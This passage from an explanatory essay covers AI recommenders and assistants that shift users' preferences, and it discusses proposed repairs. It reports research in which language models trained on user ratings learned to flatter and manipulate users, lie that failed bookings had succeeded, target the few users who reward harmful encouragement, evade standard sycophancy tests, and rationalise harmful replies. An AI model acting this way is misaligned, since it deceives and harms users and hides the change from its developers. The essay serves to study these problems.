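Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* with simulated users, whose preferences they could observe directly. The users began with similar preferences, which drifted towards whatever they expected the system to serve well. Users with certain preferences chose more predictably, so a recommender could get more engagement by shifting users towards those preferences.

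The researchers trained one recommender to maximise immediate engagement and another to maximise engagement over a longer horizon. They scored the items users chose by three sets of preferences: the users' current ones, their initial ones, and the ones they would have developed with a recommender that showed items at random. They used the last set to estimate how preferences drift naturally.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural drift |
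|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender moved users' preferences far from where they started and toward the same region. It scored best when judged by the preferences it had helped create and worst when judged by the other two sets of preferences, much as flattery does in the three-turn example. The short-horizon recommender had the same effect to a lesser degree.

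The penalised recommender was trained on all three scores with equal weight, so its high scores in the last two columns are unsurprising. Its loss of engagement is more informative. The loss is about 30%, although the paper describes it as slight, and it leaves the penalised system with less engagement than even the short-horizon one.

A developer can't observe real users' preferences this way, so the researchers also trained a neural network to infer preferences from 7,500 histories of what users had seen and chosen, and used it to simulate users. When tested on the original users, a penalised recommender trained on the simulated ones had a combined score of 15.52, almost as high as the 16.05 for one trained directly on the original users. However, the network needed a roughly correct rule for how preferences produce choices. The researchers also designed the environment to reward changing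 users' preferences, and they say that not all real settings do.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test on language models in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which its developer had already trained to behave safely. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, and the researchers trained it to make highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

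The conversations covered personal problems, travel bookings, advice on risky choices, and politics. Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage harmful habits in users who wanted encouragement, claim that failed bookings had succeeded, play down the drawbacks of risky choices, and agree with extreme political views. Larger models from another family also became more harmful.

In these runs, every simulated user rewarded the bad behaviour. The researchers also ran the conversations about personal problems with populations in which most users rewarded good advice. Even when only 2% rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and gave it only to them. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model, so a developer relying on those tests would have missed the change.

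Adding safety examples to the training data did little to prevent the behaviour, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations often helped. With bookings, though, filtering stopped the lies but led the model to talk users out of booking at all, which is harder to detect.

Most of this behaviour exploits wants and false beliefs that users already have, so it is only indirect evidence about changing tastes. The advice on risky choices comes closest to direct evidence. Simulated users who took the risk enjoyed it and rated later replies more highly, so the model learned to omit drawbacks to get more users to take it. But the researchers used no real users, built that enjoyment into the simulation, and call the setup unrealistic. Their conversations lasted only one or two turns, which confirms that a short horizon doesn't prevent influence.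 Training over up to ten turns was too unstable to show whether a longer horizon makes the influence worse.

### Three proposed repairs

A developer can penalise an assistant for moving its user's preferences away from their natural drift, as in the recommender experiment. But natural drift is hard to define for an assistant's user. An assistant that replied at random would be a useless baseline, and a user without this assistant might use another. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) lets the developer choose a reference policy and limits how far preferences may depart, within a given period, from what they would have been under that policy. A developer who can't observe preferences can compare what people choose in a fixed situation.

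In the earlier example of two groups of students, 20% of those with an assistant and 32% of those without one still preferred to work problems out. A limit of 10 percentage points on the difference between the groups would reject this assistant. It would also reject a tutor who raised the share to 44%, because it limits the size of a change whether the change is good or bad. If the developer reset the baseline to users' current preferences every month, many small changes could each pass and still add up to a large one.

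Farquhar, Carey and Everitt take a different approach in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022). They count an action's effect on the objective only along causal paths that avoid a *delicate state*, which here would be the user's taste. The assistant evaluates each action as if her taste had developed as it would after a baseline action. With plain replies as the baseline, three flattering replies are worth 12, so the assistant has no reason to flatter her.

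This removes the reward for changing her taste, but it doesn't keep her taste from changing. If flattery were worth 6 by her initial taste, three flattering replies would total 18 under the path-specific objective, compared with 15 for plain ones. The assistant would flatter her for the immediate benefit, and her taste would change as a side effect. The method is safe only if such side effects are mild. Carroll and colleagues point out that a simulated recommender in the path-specific work itself gives reason to doubt that they are mild in many real settings. The developer also needs a causal model good enough to calculate what her taste would have been.

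A third repair concerns how the assistant learns what to optimise. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020), Armstrong and colleagues study programs that learn their reward function while they act. Such a program may learn to influence the evidence towards a reward function that is easy to satisfy. A learning process is *unriggable* if no policy can change, on average, which reward function the program learns. It is *uninfluenceable* if the program learns about facts its actions can't alter.

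Unriggable learning isn't enough. Suppose an assistant thinks a student is equally likely to want hints or solutions. If it could record the opposite of her answer, it would still expect to learn "hints" half the time and "solutions" half the time. The average would be unchanged, but the assistant would always be wrong about what she wanted.

Uninfluenceable learning avoids rewarding the assistant for changing its user's tastes. The developer could, for example, define the target as what the student wanted on 1 January, which nothing the assistant does in February can change. Her later ratings would count only as evidence of what she wanted then. But the developer would need a rule for inferring her January wishes from her April ratings, and the assistant would have no reason to respect a genuine change of mind. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* concedes that such processes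 require people to settle a great deal in advance. If a program learns by asking a parent, for instance, someone must define "asking" and "parent".

### Teaching also changes tastes

An objective that forbids all influence on a user's tastes would also forbid welcome influence. A good maths teacher hopes her students will come to enjoy solving problems. Therapists and friends who give advice also change what people want, and often that is why people go to them.

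The three-turn example could just as well describe teaching. Suppose a finished solution is worth 5 to the student each evening. Working through a hard problem is worth 4 at first, but it gives her a taste for problem-solving, and from then on it is worth 9. The totals are the same as for flattery, so any objective that depends only on these numbers must treat teaching and flattery alike. Both score higher than the alternative under real-time reward and lower under initial reward.

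Carroll and colleagues make the same point with two stories that have the same mathematical structure. In one, a system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, which he dreads now but would welcome afterwards. In the other, an AI trainer can nudge Diana off the sofa, which she doesn't want while she is tired but is glad about once she has energy. Most people would object more to the first than to the second, so they must be relying on something the mathematical model leaves out.

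The numbers describe the student's short-run utility but leave out her long-run preferences, including her preference for passing the June exam. Suppose passing is worth 6 to her whichever taste she has, and she will pass only if she does the hard problems. The problems are then worth 12 + 6 = 18 by her initial taste and 33 by her later taste, while the solutions are worth 15 by either. Teaching now passes the ParetoUD test with finished solutions as the baseline, while flattery still fails because it doesn't help her pass the exam. The test therefore doesn't have to forbid all influence, but its result now depends on how much she cares about the exam. If passing were worth only 2 to her, teaching would fail as well.

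Even when a change is an improvement by every taste, the test may not determine which change to make. Carroll and colleagues describe Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Staying undecided is the worst outcome by all of Taylor's possible tastes, so the test allows the assistant to push Taylor toward either career. The assistant would then be choosing Taylor's career, and Taylor would be glad afterwards either way.

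Other tests depend on how the influence happens. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), which concerns robots that adapt to their users, accepts influence that serves the user's own goals, is transparent, and allows informed refusal. A tutor can meet these conditions by telling the student why it gives hints and letting her turn them off. An assistant that flatters her to earn higher ratings fails the first condition, because the flattery serves its training objective and not her goals.

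None of these conditions is easy to check. Transparency may not be enough, since warning people about biased writing suggestions didn't stop the suggestions from shifting their attitudes. A developer also can't rely on the assistant's account of whose goals it serves. When Williams and colleagues had a trained model write out its reasoning, it almost always justified harmful replies by appealing to the user's well-being.

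The user could instead say beforehand which changes she would welcome. The student might want solutions tonight and still want to become someone who enjoys hard problems, but she would probably not want to become fonder of flattery. Carroll and colleagues note that their model can't express such wishes directly, and suggest letting reward functions evaluate the change from one reward function to another. That would help distinguish the teacher from the flatterer, but she would be judging a taste she has never had, possibly based on what the assistant has told her about it.
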